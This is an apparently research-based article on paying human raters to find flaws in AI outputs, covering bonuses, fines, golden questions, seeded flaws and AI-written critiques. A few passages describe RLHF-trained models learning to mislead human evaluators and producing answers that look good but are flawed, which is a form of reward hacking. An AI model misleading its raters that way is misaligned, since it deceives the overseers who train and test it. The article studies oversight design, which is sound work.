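# Paying raters to find flaws: bonuses, penalties and the effect of AI assistance

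## What raters do and how they can be paid

Companies that develop AI models pay people, known as raters, to judge what the models produce. Raters read an answer, a summary or a program and report what is wrong with it. The developer then uses their reports to train or test the model. A flaw is an error or omission that a rater ought to find. The simplest way to pay raters is a fixed sum per item or per hour, which stays the same whether they find a flaw or overlook it. An employer can also tie pay to flaws, by paying extra for each one that a later check confirms or by charging the rater for each one missed. This is harder than it sounds because careful checking takes time, many items contain no flaws, and somebody has to decide whether a reported flaw is real. An AI system can now draft the report and leave the rater to approve it.

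### The rater's task

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, an OpenAI study by McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), gives a typical case. A user wants a Python function that opens the file at a given path but refuses any file outside the directory /safedir. ChatGPT's answer converts the path to its absolute form and then uses startswith() to test whether the result begins with "/safedir". The function wrongly opens /safedir_private/passwords, because that path also begins with those characters. A symbolic link, an entry inside the directory that points to a file somewhere else, also passes the test. The rater has to notice these flaws in code that looks correct and explain them clearly enough for someone else to act on them.

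The raters in the OpenAI study came from the pool of contractors who supply training data for ChatGPT, and they reported a median of five years' experience with Python. They could run the code and consult manuals, and they took a median of around fifty minutes to write up one answer. Other rating work is much faster. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people to check single AI-written sentences for factual accuracy, and their unaided raters checked about 25 an hour.

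The start-up Mercor, which sells training data to AI companies, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). That averages just over $130 each. Rates depend heavily on expertise. Recruiters were offering attorneys $400 an hour in October 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). The median advertised rate for coding evaluation was $60 an hour in early December, according to *AI Training Coding Jobs* (2026) from AITraining.jobs, a job board that earns commission on some of its links. Advertised rates tend to overstate earnings, though. Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* reports a survey of 160 data workers in the United States by a union and the group TechEquity. The workers reported a median wage of $15 an hour. Two thirds of them spent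 at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and only 30% were paid for that time.

### Why a missed flaw matters

A missed flaw makes a model look better than it is in testing, and can change the model itself in training. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The developer collects human ratings of a sample of outputs and trains a second model, the reward model, to imitate those ratings. The developer then adjusts the original model so that its outputs score well with the reward model. The developer wants programs that work, but raters, often under time pressure, approve programs that seem to work, and the reward model learns only from their ratings. If raters miss the flaw in the /safedir function and approve it, training favours checks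 that look secure. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) warned that a model with careless evaluators might learn to produce answers that look good to them but are systematically flawed.

It is less clear how strongly this happens in practice. Wen and colleagues reported that after RLHF their raters accepted wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points on questions about long stories and 18 points on programming problems. Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later examined the experiment's code. In ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they report that the stories had been cut so short that in 86–88% of cases the model in training could not have worked out the answer, and that the reward model was not given the story at all. When they repaired one of the story settings,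 training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They did not rerun the part with human raters. Optimising a model for people's approval still gives it an incentive to mislead them, as all three accept, but these flaws make the experiment a poor guide to the size of the effect.

The evidence that missed flaws reach the training data is firmer. McAleese and colleagues re-examined ChatGPT training answers that one rater had called "flawless". A second rater, working without AI help, rated 6% of them markedly lower. Among the answers in which an AI critic had flagged a problem, reviewers who saw its comments agreed that 24% deserved a substantially lower rating. Because the critic had selected these answers, the 24% is not an estimate for "flawless" answers in general.

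### Four outcomes for an item

A rater checking an item can find a flaw, miss a flaw, raise a false alarm about a sound item, or correctly pass a sound item. The table gives invented figures for a rater who has checked 100 items.

| | Item has a flaw | Item has no flaw | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater reports a flaw | 12 (flaw found) | 4 (false alarm) | 16 |
| Rater reports nothing | 8 (miss) | 76 (correct pass) | 84 |
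| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Prevalence, written *q*, is the share of items that contain a flaw, which is 20% in this batch. Recall is the share of real flaws that the rater reports, here 12 out of 20, or 60%. Precision is the share of reported flaws that are real, here 12 out of 16, or 75%. Plain accuracy, the share of all items judged correctly, is 88%, but a rater who passed all 100 items without reading them would score 80%.

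Rare flaws make the comparison worse. Suppose the same rater, just as attentive as before, receives 100 items of which only 5 contain a flaw. With recall *r* of 60%, the rater finds 3 of them. The rater also raises a false alarm on the same fraction *f* of sound items as before, 5%, which now makes nearly 5 false alarms. Precision is

*qr* / (*qr* + (1 − *q*)*f*),

and it falls from 75% to about 39%, although nothing about the rater has changed. Accuracy is now about 93%, while the person who reads nothing scores 95%.

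Real raters can have considerably lower recall than the one in the table. Saunders and colleagues had people write summaries with a deliberately hidden flaw, then asked other raters to criticise the summaries. Raters without AI help had low recall, finding the hidden flaw 27% of the time. Their precision was decent, as the people who had written the summaries judged 73% of their criticisms valid.

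A single report can also contain both a false alarm and a miss. A rater might complain that the /safedir function opens files only for reading, when the user never asked for anything else, and overlook the problem with startswith(). Raising recall also tends to lower precision. McAleese and colleagues found that critiques making more claims were more likely to catch a given bug and more likely to include a spurious one. They did not know which balance would be best for training. Both measures seem to matter. In *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight*, Cen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models on experts' critiques of AI-written video captions. The models' performance depended on the critiques' precision, their recall and whether they explained how to fix the caption.

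### The parts of a pay scheme

Raters earn base pay by the item or by the hour. Per-item pay, or a piece rate, is common where items are short and similar. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a multilingual test of AI models, offered contributors who chose money over co-authorship $0.50 to $0.70 for each question-and-answer pair, with the rate rising as they delivered more. These contributors supplied material rather than judging it, but piece rates work the same way for raters. A rater paid by the item earns the same for the /safedir function whether they glance at it for five minutes or test it for fifty.

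Hourly pay removes that incentive to rush. *When Reviews Disagree* (2026), which had annotators look for contradictions between reviews of scientific papers, paid by the hour because the reviews varied so much in length and difficulty. Annotators took 30 to 40 minutes on average for each pair of reviews. But a tight time target makes hourly pay work more like a piece rate. In the survey by Communications Workers of America and TechEquity, more than half of the workers with such targets felt that the time was often too short to complete the task accurately.

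A performance bonus is extra pay that depends on measured quality, so the employer needs something to measure against. Employers commonly use golden questions, which are items whose right answers they already know, mixed in with the rest. In an experiment for *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025), each annotator did nine tasks, two of them golden. Bonuses vary widely in size. The annotators of *MRMR* (2025), a test of how well AI systems retrieve text and images, earned a base rate of $7 an hour, adjusted by about 10% for quality. In one part of their study, Jain and colleagues offered raters a bonus equal to their hourly rate if they completed at least six ratings and got 80% right. A bonus for accuracy rewards raters equally for finding a flaw and for correctly passing sound work. A reward *B* for each confirmed flaw is narrower, because a rater who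 spends fifty minutes establishing that a program is sound earns nothing extra.

An employer can penalize errors by charging the rater *M* for a miss or *F* for a false alarm. To charge for a miss, the employer has to know that the flaw was there, which requires golden questions, seeded flaws (errors inserted on purpose) or a second check. An employer can also penalize errors by paying less for them, without taking money back. Wen and colleagues paid their programming raters $9 for a correct verdict at full confidence, $4 for a correct verdict at 75% confidence, $2 for "unsure" or a wrong verdict at 75%, and $1 for a wrong verdict at full confidence. They wanted to discourage "unsure", and under these rates a rater with no idea which verdict was right could expect $5 from guessing with full confidence, compared with $2 from answering "unsure".

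The last part is the loss of future work. An employer who drops raters for poor quality needs an audit, a second check of a sample of each rater's finished work. At OpenAI, more experienced reviewers checked a random sample of the tasks in which contractors compared critiques, covering a median of 14% of each contractor's tasks. At that rate, a rater can expect about six in seven items to go unchecked.

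| Part of the scheme | Flaw found | Miss | False alarm | Correct pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base pay, per item or hourly | same pay | same pay | same pay | same pay |
| Bonus for accuracy | counts towards it | counts against it | counts against it | counts towards it |
| Reward for a confirmed flaw | +*B* | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Penalty for a miss | 0 | −*M* | 0 | 0 |
| Fine for a false alarm | 0 | 0 | −*F* | 0 |
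| Loss of future work | 0 | a risk, if an audit catches it | a risk, if an audit catches it | 0 |

The rater weighs all of this against the cost of checking, *c*, which is the time and effort that one item takes, expressed in money. For a coder who could earn $60 an hour elsewhere, fifty minutes on one answer costs $50. Whether checking is worth that cost depends on how *B*, *M* and *F* compare with *c*, and on how rare flaws are.

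### When an AI writes the critique

A critique is a written statement of what is wrong with a piece of work, and either a person or an AI model can write one. Bridgers (2024), in *Scalable Oversight*, calls using a model to help raters spot flaws "rater assist". The model's help can appear as advice alongside the item. Jain and colleagues put theirs in a blue box above the sentence to be checked, with a warning that it could be misleading, and the rater still had to choose a verdict. The help can also be a pre-filled report. McAleese and colleagues placed comments from their model, CriticGPT, directly in the form the contractor would otherwise have filled in, and the contractor could keep, edit or delete them and add others. Saunders and colleagues combined the two approaches. Raters saw up to eight critiques beside the summary, each with a "use" button that copied the text into their own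 report, and they edited only 15% of the critiques they used. Pre-filling can go further. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), a model wrote a set of sub-questions for one item and also answered them, and every answer favoured the same side with 100% confidence.

Either route changes what a reward for confirmed flaws pays for. CriticGPT's critique of the /safedir function identifies the startswith() problem, so a rater could collect *B* just by leaving that comment in. The critique also lists as a flaw that the function opens files only for reading, one of several points whose severity McAleese and colleagues think is overstated. A rater who leaves that in too has submitted a false alarm without any effort. Even the startswith() comment needs some checking, because its first suggested fix would block the look-alike directory but not the symbolic link. We therefore need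 evidence on whether paying for flaws leads raters to submit more real ones, and whether it still does when an AI suggests them.

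## Theory: how rewards, fines and rare flaws change a rater's choices

A rater decides how carefully to look at each item and, if something seems wrong, whether to report it. The reward *B*, the penalty *M* for a miss and the fine *F* for a false alarm influence both decisions, but a payment that makes raters more willing to report does not necessarily make them look more carefully.

### Whether to report a suspected flaw

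Take a rater who has read an item and thinks it contains a flaw with probability *p*. Assume the rater is risk-neutral, which means that they care about their average earnings and not about how much those earnings vary. A report earns *B* if the flaw is real and costs *F* if it is not, so on average it brings *pB* − (1 − *p*)*F*. Silence costs *M* if the flaw is real, an average of −*pM*. Reporting is the better choice when

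*pB* − (1 − *p*)*F* > −*pM*,

which rearranges to

*p* > *F* / (*B* + *M* + *F*).

With *B* = $2, *M* = $1 and *F* = $1, the threshold is 25%. Suppose the rater thinks there is a 30% chance that the startswith() test in the /safedir function is unsafe. Reporting it loses 10 cents on average and staying silent loses 30 cents, so the rater should report it, even though they will probably pay the fine. At 20%, staying silent loses less. Without a fine, the threshold drops to zero, and it pays to report anything with any chance of being a flaw.

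An employer can also choose the threshold first and set the payments to produce it. If a miss does three times as much damage as a false alarm, *B* + *M* should be three times *F*, which again gives a threshold of 25%. This works only if the employer knows the relative damage.

Signal detection theory treats a rater's threshold and their ability to tell good work from bad as separate quantities. The rater forms an impression of how suspicious each item is. Flawed items look more suspicious on average, but the two groups overlap, so at any threshold the rater misses some flawed items and flags some sound ones. The usual measure of ability is *d′* ("d-prime"), the distance between the two groups' averages in units of their standard deviation. If the impressions in each group follow bell curves of equal width, the rater in the earlier table, with 60% recall and false alarms on 5% of sound items,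 has a *d′* of about 1.9.

Payments change the rater's cut-off but not *d′*, unless they also lead the rater to look harder or learn more. At a prevalence of 20%, the payments above would make it profitable for this rater to use a more lenient cut-off than in the table. The rater would find 79% of the flaws and raise false alarms on 14% of sound items, and precision would fall from 75% to 59%. At a prevalence of 5%, the rater should become stricter under the same payments, because most of the items that look mildly suspicious are now sound. Recall would drop to 49% and the false-alarm rate to 3%. With *F* still at $1, *B* + *M* would have to be a little over $14 to bring recall back to 79%.

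If confirmed flaws rise after an employer introduces a bonus, raters may be looking harder, or they may only be reporting doubts they used to keep to themselves. The employer has to count false alarms as well to tell the difference.

### Whether to look carefully

Before opening an item, the rater knows only the prevalence *q*. Suppose that a careful check costs *c* and always reveals the truth. The rater can check and then report accurately, which brings *qB* − *c* on average. They can pass the item unread, which brings −*qM*, or report a flaw unread, which brings *qB* − (1 − *q*)*F*. Comparing these, checking beats passing the item unread only if

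*q*(*B* + *M*) > *c*,

and it beats reporting a flaw unread only if

(1 − *q*)*F* > *c*.

Checking pays only when both conditions hold. The table shows the rater's average gain or loss per item, on top of base pay, when a check costs 50 cents and the payments are the same as before.

| Prevalence | Check, then report accurately | Pass unread | Report a flaw unread | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
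| 5% | −$0.40 | −$0.05 | −$0.85 | Pass unread |
| 20% | −$0.10 | −$0.20 | −$0.40 | Check |
| 40% | +$0.30 | −$0.40 | +$0.20 | Check |
| 60% | +$0.70 | −$0.60 | +$0.80 | Report unread |

Checking is the rater's best choice when prevalence is between about 17% and 50%. At 5%, an employer would have to raise *B* + *M* above $10 to make it the best choice. At 20%, checking is the best choice but still loses the rater 10 cents an item, so base pay has to cover that loss or the rater would do better to take other work. If a check costs more than *F*(*B* + *M*)/(*B* + *M* + *F*), which is 75 cents here, checking is not the best choice at any prevalence.

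*AI-Augmented Research* (2026) proves a result of the same form for someone who can ignore an AI's answer, trust it or verify it. If a correct answer is worth *V*, trusting a wrong one does damage *D* and verifying takes effort *c*, then verifying is the best choice only when the chance that the answer is correct lies between *c*/*V* and 1 − *c*/*D*. Below that range it is better to ignore the answer, and above it to trust the answer without checking.

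The required sums are large when checking is slow. For the earlier coder, whose *c* is $50, a careful check pays at a prevalence of 20% only if *B* + *M* exceeds $250 and *F* exceeds $62.50.

Real checks also miss things. With recall *r* and a false alarm rate *f*, the condition for preferring a check to an unread pass becomes

*qr*(*B* + *M*) − (1 − *q*)*fF* > *c*.

For the rater with 60% recall and a 5% false alarm rate, the left side is 32 cents at a prevalence of 20%. The check costs 50 cents, so this rater should pass the item unread, although a perfect checker should not. A higher prevalence would not make checking the best choice for this rater, because the left side reaches 50 cents only when about 30% of items have flaws, and by then it is more profitable to report every item unread. Better tools or training can partly substitute for a higher reward, since raising *r* from 60% to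 90% adds as much to the first term as raising *B* + *M* by half.

The formulas treat *B* and *M* as interchangeable because only their sum matters, but they affect a risk-averse rater differently. If the scheme has only a penalty for misses, checking is the safe choice, because it costs *c* for certain while passing an item unread might cost *M*. If it has only a reward, checking is a gamble, because the rater may find nothing. A risk-averse rater may therefore check to avoid a $10 penalty but not to earn a $10 reward. Rare flaws make the gamble even less attractive. A rater who checks 20 items at a prevalence of 5% has a 36% chance of finding no flaws and earning no reward.

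In the model, a rater also checks either fully or not at all, and starts checking once flaws reach a specific prevalence. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested a related prediction on an AI reviewer, a Claude model that could check another AI's draft by looking up the lines of a company's financial statement one at a time. Nine lookups covered every line. When the reviewer knew the true error rate, it checked more as that rate rose. At an error rate of 5%, a full check meant a loss of 27 minutes and skipping it meant an expected loss of 30, and the reviewer checked every line in 54% of cases. It used partial checks less than the paper's theory recommends. No people took part, so the experiment shows only that one AI reviewer responded to prevalence in roughly the expected direction.

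### When flaws respond to checking

So far the prevalence of flaws has been fixed, as it is for a batch of finished answers. But people who expect a check may work more carefully, and a model in training can adapt to what raters catch. Game theorists study such situations as inspection games, in which one side decides whether to break a rule and the other decides whether to pay for an inspection. *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962) works out how to spread a limited number of inspections over events such as seismic shocks under a nuclear test ban. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys later uses in auditing, insurance and environmental surveillance.

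*Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) sets out a simple model, which applies to rating as follows. A contractor writes answers and a rater checks them. A careless answer saves the writer *g* in effort but brings a punishment *P* if the rater catches it. Checking costs the rater *c*, and each careless answer caught earns the rater *B*. If writers were always careful, raters would stop checking, and writers would then become careless. In the only stable outcome, or Nash equilibrium, both sides vary what they do. Writers are careless at a rate of *c*/*B*, which leaves raters with nothing to gain by checking more or less. Raters check at a rate of *g*/*P*, which leaves writers with nothing to gain by being more or less careful.

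With *c* at 50 cents and *B* at $3, writers hand in careless work 17% of the time, which equals the break-even prevalence above. If the employer raises *B* to $10, carelessness falls to 5%, but raters check no more often. If the employer instead raises the punishment for writers, raters check less and writers are just as careless as before. *Penalty has no Impact on Crime* (Tsebelis, 1990) used a game between criminals and the police to argue that penalties do not reduce crime. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) applies the same logic to an AI system that solves tasks and another that audits it, and calls the result the "paradox of penalties".

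Weissing and Ostrom (1991) replied to Tsebelis that his paradox holds only in some cases. If an employer announces an audit rate and sticks to it, for example, a bigger punishment does discourage carelessness, because the employer doesn't cut back on audits in response.

People in laboratory experiments also depart from the equilibrium. Rauhut and Junker had 196 people play a game in which some could steal from each other and others could pay 5 points to inspect them, earning 10 points for each theft they caught. The punishment for a theft was 6 points in one half of the game and 25 in the other. In theory, the harsher punishment should have cut inspections from 83% to 20% and left thefts at 50%. Instead it reduced both, and affected thefts more. *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?* (Rauhut, 2015) varied the inspectors' reward instead of the punishment, with 200 people. Higher rewards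 led to fewer thefts, as the theory predicts, but also to more inspections, which the theory doesn't predict. This is fairly good news for employers, since paying checkers more seems to increase checking as well as deter careless work.

However, the number of offenders an inspector catches is a poor measure of how hard the inspector works. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* (Buechel and Muehlheusser, 2014) models an authority that sees only this number. Suppose inspection deters people, so that the share who offend equals 100% minus the chance of being caught. If an inspector catches 20% of offenders, 80% of people offend and the inspector detects 16 offenders per 100 people. If an inspector catches 80%, only 20% offend and the inspector also detects 16. Both inspectors earn the same if rewards depend only on detections, but the first does less work. In this example, no such reward can persuade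 a self-interested inspector to catch more than half of offenders, because beyond that point extra vigilance deters so many people that detections fall. Raters paid per flaw would have the same reason to hold back if their reports made the next batch cleaner.

### Flaws that are easy to count

A single reward *B* is also the same for every flaw, but some flaws take more work than others. An inconsistent variable name is quick to find and easy to confirm, while a security hole may take an hour to establish. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives the standard account of jobs with several parts, only some of which the employer can measure. In such jobs, pay affects where workers direct their attention as well as how hard they work. The paper's example is a proposal to pay teachers by their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill basic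 skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests did not measure.

Suppose a rater can find a minor flaw in two minutes and a serious one in fifty, and each confirmed flaw earns $2. Minor flaws then pay $1 a minute and serious ones 4 cents a minute. A rater who wants to earn as much as possible will list naming problems and never test whether the /safedir function can be tricked. The employer would have to offer $50 for a serious flaw to make the two searches pay equally well, which is possible only if somebody can confirm serious flaws and tell them from minor ones. If nobody can, every increase in the reward for minor flaws makes searching for serious ones less attractive by comparison.

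Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the best contract in such a case may contain no incentives. They consider a building contractor who divides time between something measurable, such as finishing on schedule, and something essential but unmeasurable, such as attention to detail. They assume that the contractor is willing to work up to a point without extra pay and does not mind how that time is split. Under a fixed wage, the homeowner can ask for a sensible split and get it. If finishing on schedule earns even a small bonus, the contractor spends all their time on that, and the job becomes worthless to the homeowner because it gets no attention to detail. The fixed wage is therefore better, even for a contractor who does not mind risk.

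The result is stark because it assumes that an hour spent on one part of the job is an hour lost to the other, and that the work is worthless if the unmeasured part gets no attention. These assumptions may not hold as strictly for rating. A rater who traces a program line by line to find small bugs has already done much of the work of finding a large one. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that when effort on the measured part makes the unmeasured part easier, the case for rewarding the measured part gets stronger. A bonus for bugs in code might therefore help raters find serious flaws, while a bonus for spelling mistakes would mostly distract from them.

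As a remedy, Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest giving the easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong incentives, and the rest to another, with weaker ones. For rating, this would mean paying some raters per confirmed flaw to find errors that a test can settle, and paying others a fixed wage to look for problems that need judgement. By the same reasoning, they conclude that maintaining quality under a piece rate would be expensive or impossible if the employer measures it poorly.

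### The verifier's dilemma

The condition *q*(*B* + *M*) > *c* means that as work improves and flaws become rarer, people need larger incentives to keep checking it. The required *B* + *M* grows in proportion to 1/*q*. If a check costs 50 cents, *B* + *M* must exceed $10 when 5% of items have flaws, $50 when 1% do and $500 when 0.1% do.

Researchers in distributed computing met this problem in cryptocurrencies, and Luu, Teutsch and colleagues (2015) named it the "verifier's dilemma". In Ethereum as it worked at the time, participants called miners competed to add the next block of transactions to a shared ledger, and the winner earned newly created currency. Miners were supposed to verify one another's blocks before building on them, but earned nothing for it. As *Data-Driven Model-Based Analysis of the Ethereum Verifier's Dilemma* (2020) explains, a miner who skipped verification could use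 the time to mine. That miner risked building on an invalid block and losing the reward for their own work. *A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (Teutsch and Reitwießner, 2017) attributes a split in the Bitcoin ledger in July 2015 to the dilemma.

*It Takes Two* (Zhao, Chen and Zhou, 2024) states a theorem about systems where honest work always passes, checking costs something, and a checker can answer only "success" or "fail". In such a system, no payment scheme can make it stable for everyone to work honestly and for every checker to check. If all work is honest, the answer is always "success", so a checker can give that answer without looking and save the cost. Once checkers stop looking, cheating becomes profitable again. A larger reward does not solve this, because any fixed reward is too small once cheating is rare enough.

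Teutsch and Reitwießner rejected two simple ways to pay checkers. Paying for each check encourages people to take part but gives them no reason to look closely. Paying only for bugs gives them a reason to look only if they think there may be bugs to find. Their system, TrueBit, therefore offers a large prize for bugs and forces the people who solve tasks to submit a wrong answer about once in a thousand tasks, much as an employer can seed a rater's work with flaws. The prize must be big enough to cover the checks that find nothing. Teutsch and Reitwießner estimated that verification would add between 5 and 50 times the cost of the task. They also suspected that checkers might need more pay than solvers for the same amount of computing, because people dislike being rewarded only occasionally.

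*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) reaches a more optimistic conclusion about paying for the check itself. In its model, workers decide how thoroughly to verify an AI's output, and a reward that rises with the amount of verification leads a wider range of workers to verify. The two conclusions are compatible because the reward in this model depends on verification that the employer can observe. An employer can pay a rater for running the program and trying a symbolic link if it can see those steps, but not if it sees only the word "fine".

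AI assistance makes the dilemma worse if it leaves fewer errors for people to find. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) models a person who receives an AI's draft and can either submit it unchanged or work to find its errors. If the employer pays only for the accuracy of the submitted work, the payment needed to get any effort from the person grows without limit as the AI improves. When the AI is right 99% of the time, submitting its draft unchanged already gives 99% accuracy, and perfect checking could add only one percentage point.

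### Pride, habit and fairness

Raters may check carefully even without bonuses or fines, because they take pride in their work, out of habit, or because they think a fair wage deserves honest effort. Teutsch and Reitwießner thought that in a large public system, most likely no one loyally contributes computing power for no reward. That may be reasonable for anonymous cryptocurrency miners. Holmstrom and Milgrom, however, assume that workers enjoy working up to a point, and their case for fixed wages depends on that assumption.

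Pride is easy to add to the model. Let *v* be what it is worth to the rater, in money, to have done a proper check. Checking then beats passing an item unread when

*q*(*B* + *M*) + *v* > *c*.

When 5% of items have flaws, checking an item raises a rater's expected pay by 15 cents under the original payments. If a rater would need 50 cents to make up for the effort of checking, they will still check if they value doing the job properly at more than 35 cents an item. This may be why some raters work carefully even when they are paid by the hour, with no reward for finding flaws.

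The models' predictions about direction mostly still hold after this change. Raters differ in *v*, so a higher reward should persuade some to start checking, while others already check or still find the reward too small. The response should therefore be gradual instead of a sudden switch at 17%. Checking should still decline as flaws become rarer or harder to find, and removing the fine for false alarms should still lead raters to report more doubtful flaws. The models are much less useful for predicting the size of these effects, because nobody knows *v* in advance.

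A larger reward can also lead a strongly motivated inspector to monitor less. In Buechel and Muehlheusser's model, an inspector who cares deeply about preventing offences monitors so closely that few people offend. Raising the reward per detection gives this inspector a reason to monitor less, so that there are more offences to detect. This requires offenders who respond to monitoring, so it would not apply to a fixed batch of answers.

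More generally, the payments themselves might change *v*, the value raters place on doing the job well. When 5% of items have flaws, raising the penalty for a miss from $1 to $2 adds only 5 cents an item to the benefit of checking. If raters resent the higher penalty, and this lowers *v* by more than 5 cents an item, they will have less reason to check than before.

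## Theory: how to confirm a flaw before paying for it

A scheme that pays $2 for a real flaw and charges $1 for a miss works only if the employer can tell which reports are right and which flaws the rater overlooked. Checking this can cost as much as the rating did. Employers can use golden questions, seeded flaws, a second reviewer or comparisons between raters, but raters can exploit all of these methods.

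### Golden questions

An employer who uses golden questions scores the rater only on those items. Raters cannot tell which items count, so they must treat every item as if it might. Because only some items are scored, the payments must be larger. Suppose one item in ten is golden, and flaws are as common among golden items as elsewhere. At a prevalence of 20% and a checking cost of 50 cents, *B* + *M* must then exceed $25 instead of $2.50, and *F* must exceed $6.25 instead of about 63 cents. The employer pays these sums a tenth as often, so the average cost is much the same, but each rater's earnings depend more on luck. The employer also pays for work on golden items, which produces no new data.

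A simpler scheme gives a single bonus to raters who do well enough on the golden questions overall. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* analyses it with a principal-agent model, in which the employer (the principal) pays the rater (the agent) but cannot observe the rater's effort. The employer announces a base wage, a bonus and a test, and the rater then decides how carefully to work. The employer estimates how careful the rater was from the answers to *n* golden questions and pays the bonus if the estimate is high enough.

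Even a test with many golden questions will sometimes fail careful raters, because raters adjust their care to the test. Suppose a rater gets 90% of items right and needs 80% on the golden questions to pass. If their level of care stayed the same, they would fail about 4% of the time with 20 golden questions and practically never with 2,000. But with 2,000 questions they have no reason to keep working at 90%, since they could slip to 82% and still pass about 99% of the time. The employer can raise the pass mark until 90% is again the rater's best choice, but the mark then has to be just below 90%, and a rater working at the 90% the employer wants will sometimes miss it through bad luck.

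So the rater responds to a more precise test by taking less care, which cancels most of the gain in precision. The model measures what remains by the variance of the pass-or-fail result, which shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(*n* log *n*), whereas it would shrink exponentially if the rater's level of care were fixed. Going from 100 golden questions to 400 divides the variance by about 2.3. Under an exponential rate, the same increase would divide a variance of 0.01 by a million.

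This variance costs the employer money because risk-averse raters want higher average pay to accept it. The companion paper by Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), *How Humans Help LLMs*, compares simple contracts by how much the employer loses from not seeing effort directly. With an all-or-nothing bonus, the loss shrinks at the same slow rate, 1/√(*n* log *n*). If pay instead rises steadily with the share of monitored items that the rater gets right, the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*, so four times as many items cut it to a quarter. No other contract has a faster rate. A risk-neutral rater, such as the one in the earlier formulas, needs no extra pay for variance, so proportional pay can achieve the ideal result with any number of monitored items. However, *Golden Questions* points out that proportional pay gives the employer less precise control over how much care the rater takes, because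 there is no pass mark to aim for.

The same paper derives two criteria for choosing golden questions. Their answers should be highly certain, because if careful raters split evenly on an item, a wrong answer is not evidence of carelessness. They should also have the same format as ordinary items, or raters will recognise them and save their effort for them. The paper recommends using from a few tens to a hundred golden questions, because a small set is easier to attack, for example by raters who compare notes and spot the items that recur. To find suitable items cheaply, the paper picks those on which a reward model is most confident. On most of six datasets, when only the tenth of items with the highest confidence were counted, the model agreed with the human label on more than 90% of them.

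The paper's experiment tested the second criterion with nine items, two of which were golden questions. Ninety people recruited through the website Prolific chose the safer of two AI answers to each prompt, and earned a bonus worth half their base pay if they got both golden questions right. For half of the raters, the golden questions looked like all the others. For the rest, the same two questions carried an instruction such as "please select Response 2 to get the bonus". The other seven items measured quality. With disguised golden questions, raters who passed got 92.2% of the seven items right and raters who failed got 81.1%, a gap of 11 points. With the instructed version, the figures were 90.3% and 83.3%, a gap of 7 points. The disguised questions therefore separated good raters from poor ones somewhat better.

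That is a fairly small difference for groups of 45. Everybody was offered the bonus, so the experiment shows that golden questions can sort raters but not that they make raters more careful. Two questions with two possible answers each are also a weak test, since a rater who guesses has a one-in-four chance of passing.

Golden questions must have answers that are certain, and such questions tend to be easy. A rater could do well on them while skimming and still miss the weakness in the /safedir function. If an employer selects them by an AI model's confidence, they are also the questions that a rater's own AI assistant is most likely to get right.

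### Seeded flaws

Seeded flaws also supply known answers, and they make flaws more common, which gives raters more reason to look. Take a batch of 100 items of which 5 have flaws. Adding *x* flawed items raises prevalence to 20% when

(5 + *x*) / (100 + *x*) = 0.2,

which gives *x* = 18.75. With 19 added items, 24 out of 119 have flaws, or just over 20%. If *B* is $2, *M* is $1 and *F* is $1, a check now improves the rater's expected pay by about 61 cents over passing the item unread, compared with 15 cents before. The check costs 50 cents, so it has become worth doing. It also beats reporting a flaw unread, which would bring an average of 80 cents in fines. Raters have to know about the seeding for this to work, since their choice depends on how common they think flaws are.

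The calculation assumes that the employer can confirm natural flaws as well as inserted ones. If only inserted flaws count, they make up 16% of the batch and a check is worth 48 cents, slightly too little to make checking worthwhile. The employer would then need to add 21 items instead of 19. The fine also requires items that the employer knows to be sound. Without them, a rater could report a flaw in every item and collect the reward for each inserted one.

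Seeding does not make careful checking cheaper. A perfect checker would collect $48 in rewards from the seeded batch, including $38 for the seeded flaws. Without seeding, the employer would have to raise *B* above $9, and the five natural flaws would cost a little over $45. The seeded batch also takes longer to check, and somebody has to make the flaws and remove those items afterwards. But seeding lets the employer charge for misses, and it makes rewards steadier. The chance of finding nothing in 20 items falls from 36% to about 1%.

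Seeding also makes raters more willing to report a doubtful flaw. Before seeding, the imperfect rater from the signal detection example applies a strict cut-off to the original 100 items, finding two or three of the five flaws and raising about three false alarms. After seeding, the rater cannot tell which items the employer added, so they use a more lenient cut-off for every item. They now find about four of the five natural flaws but raise 13 false alarms. An employer who wants to keep false alarms down would have to raise *F* as well.

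The most serious weakness is that inserted errors may not resemble natural ones. Someone asked to break a working program might delete a line or change a plus to a minus, whereas the mistake in the /safedir function came from a plausible but wrong idea of how paths work. Raters who learn what inserted errors usually look like can search for those and ignore everything else. Their scores on inserted errors will then overstate how many natural ones they find. Golden questions have the same problem, but it is harder to fix here, because copying the way a model goes wrong is harder than copying the look of an ordinary item. OpenAI's tests of CriticGPT, for instance, relied partly on bugs that contractors inserted.

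Employers can reduce the problem by reusing natural flaws that earlier checks uncovered. These are realistic, but they cover only the kinds of flaw that someone has already found.

### Second reviewers and appeals

A second reviewer can confirm natural flaws by reading the rater's report and deciding whether the flaw is real, and the employer then pays accordingly. This often takes less work than rating the item again, because it is easier to check that startswith() accepts /safedir_private than to think of the possibility. The reviewer also has fewer items to check. The rater in the earlier table reported flaws in 16 out of 100 items, and a reviewer who looked only at those would catch all four false alarms.

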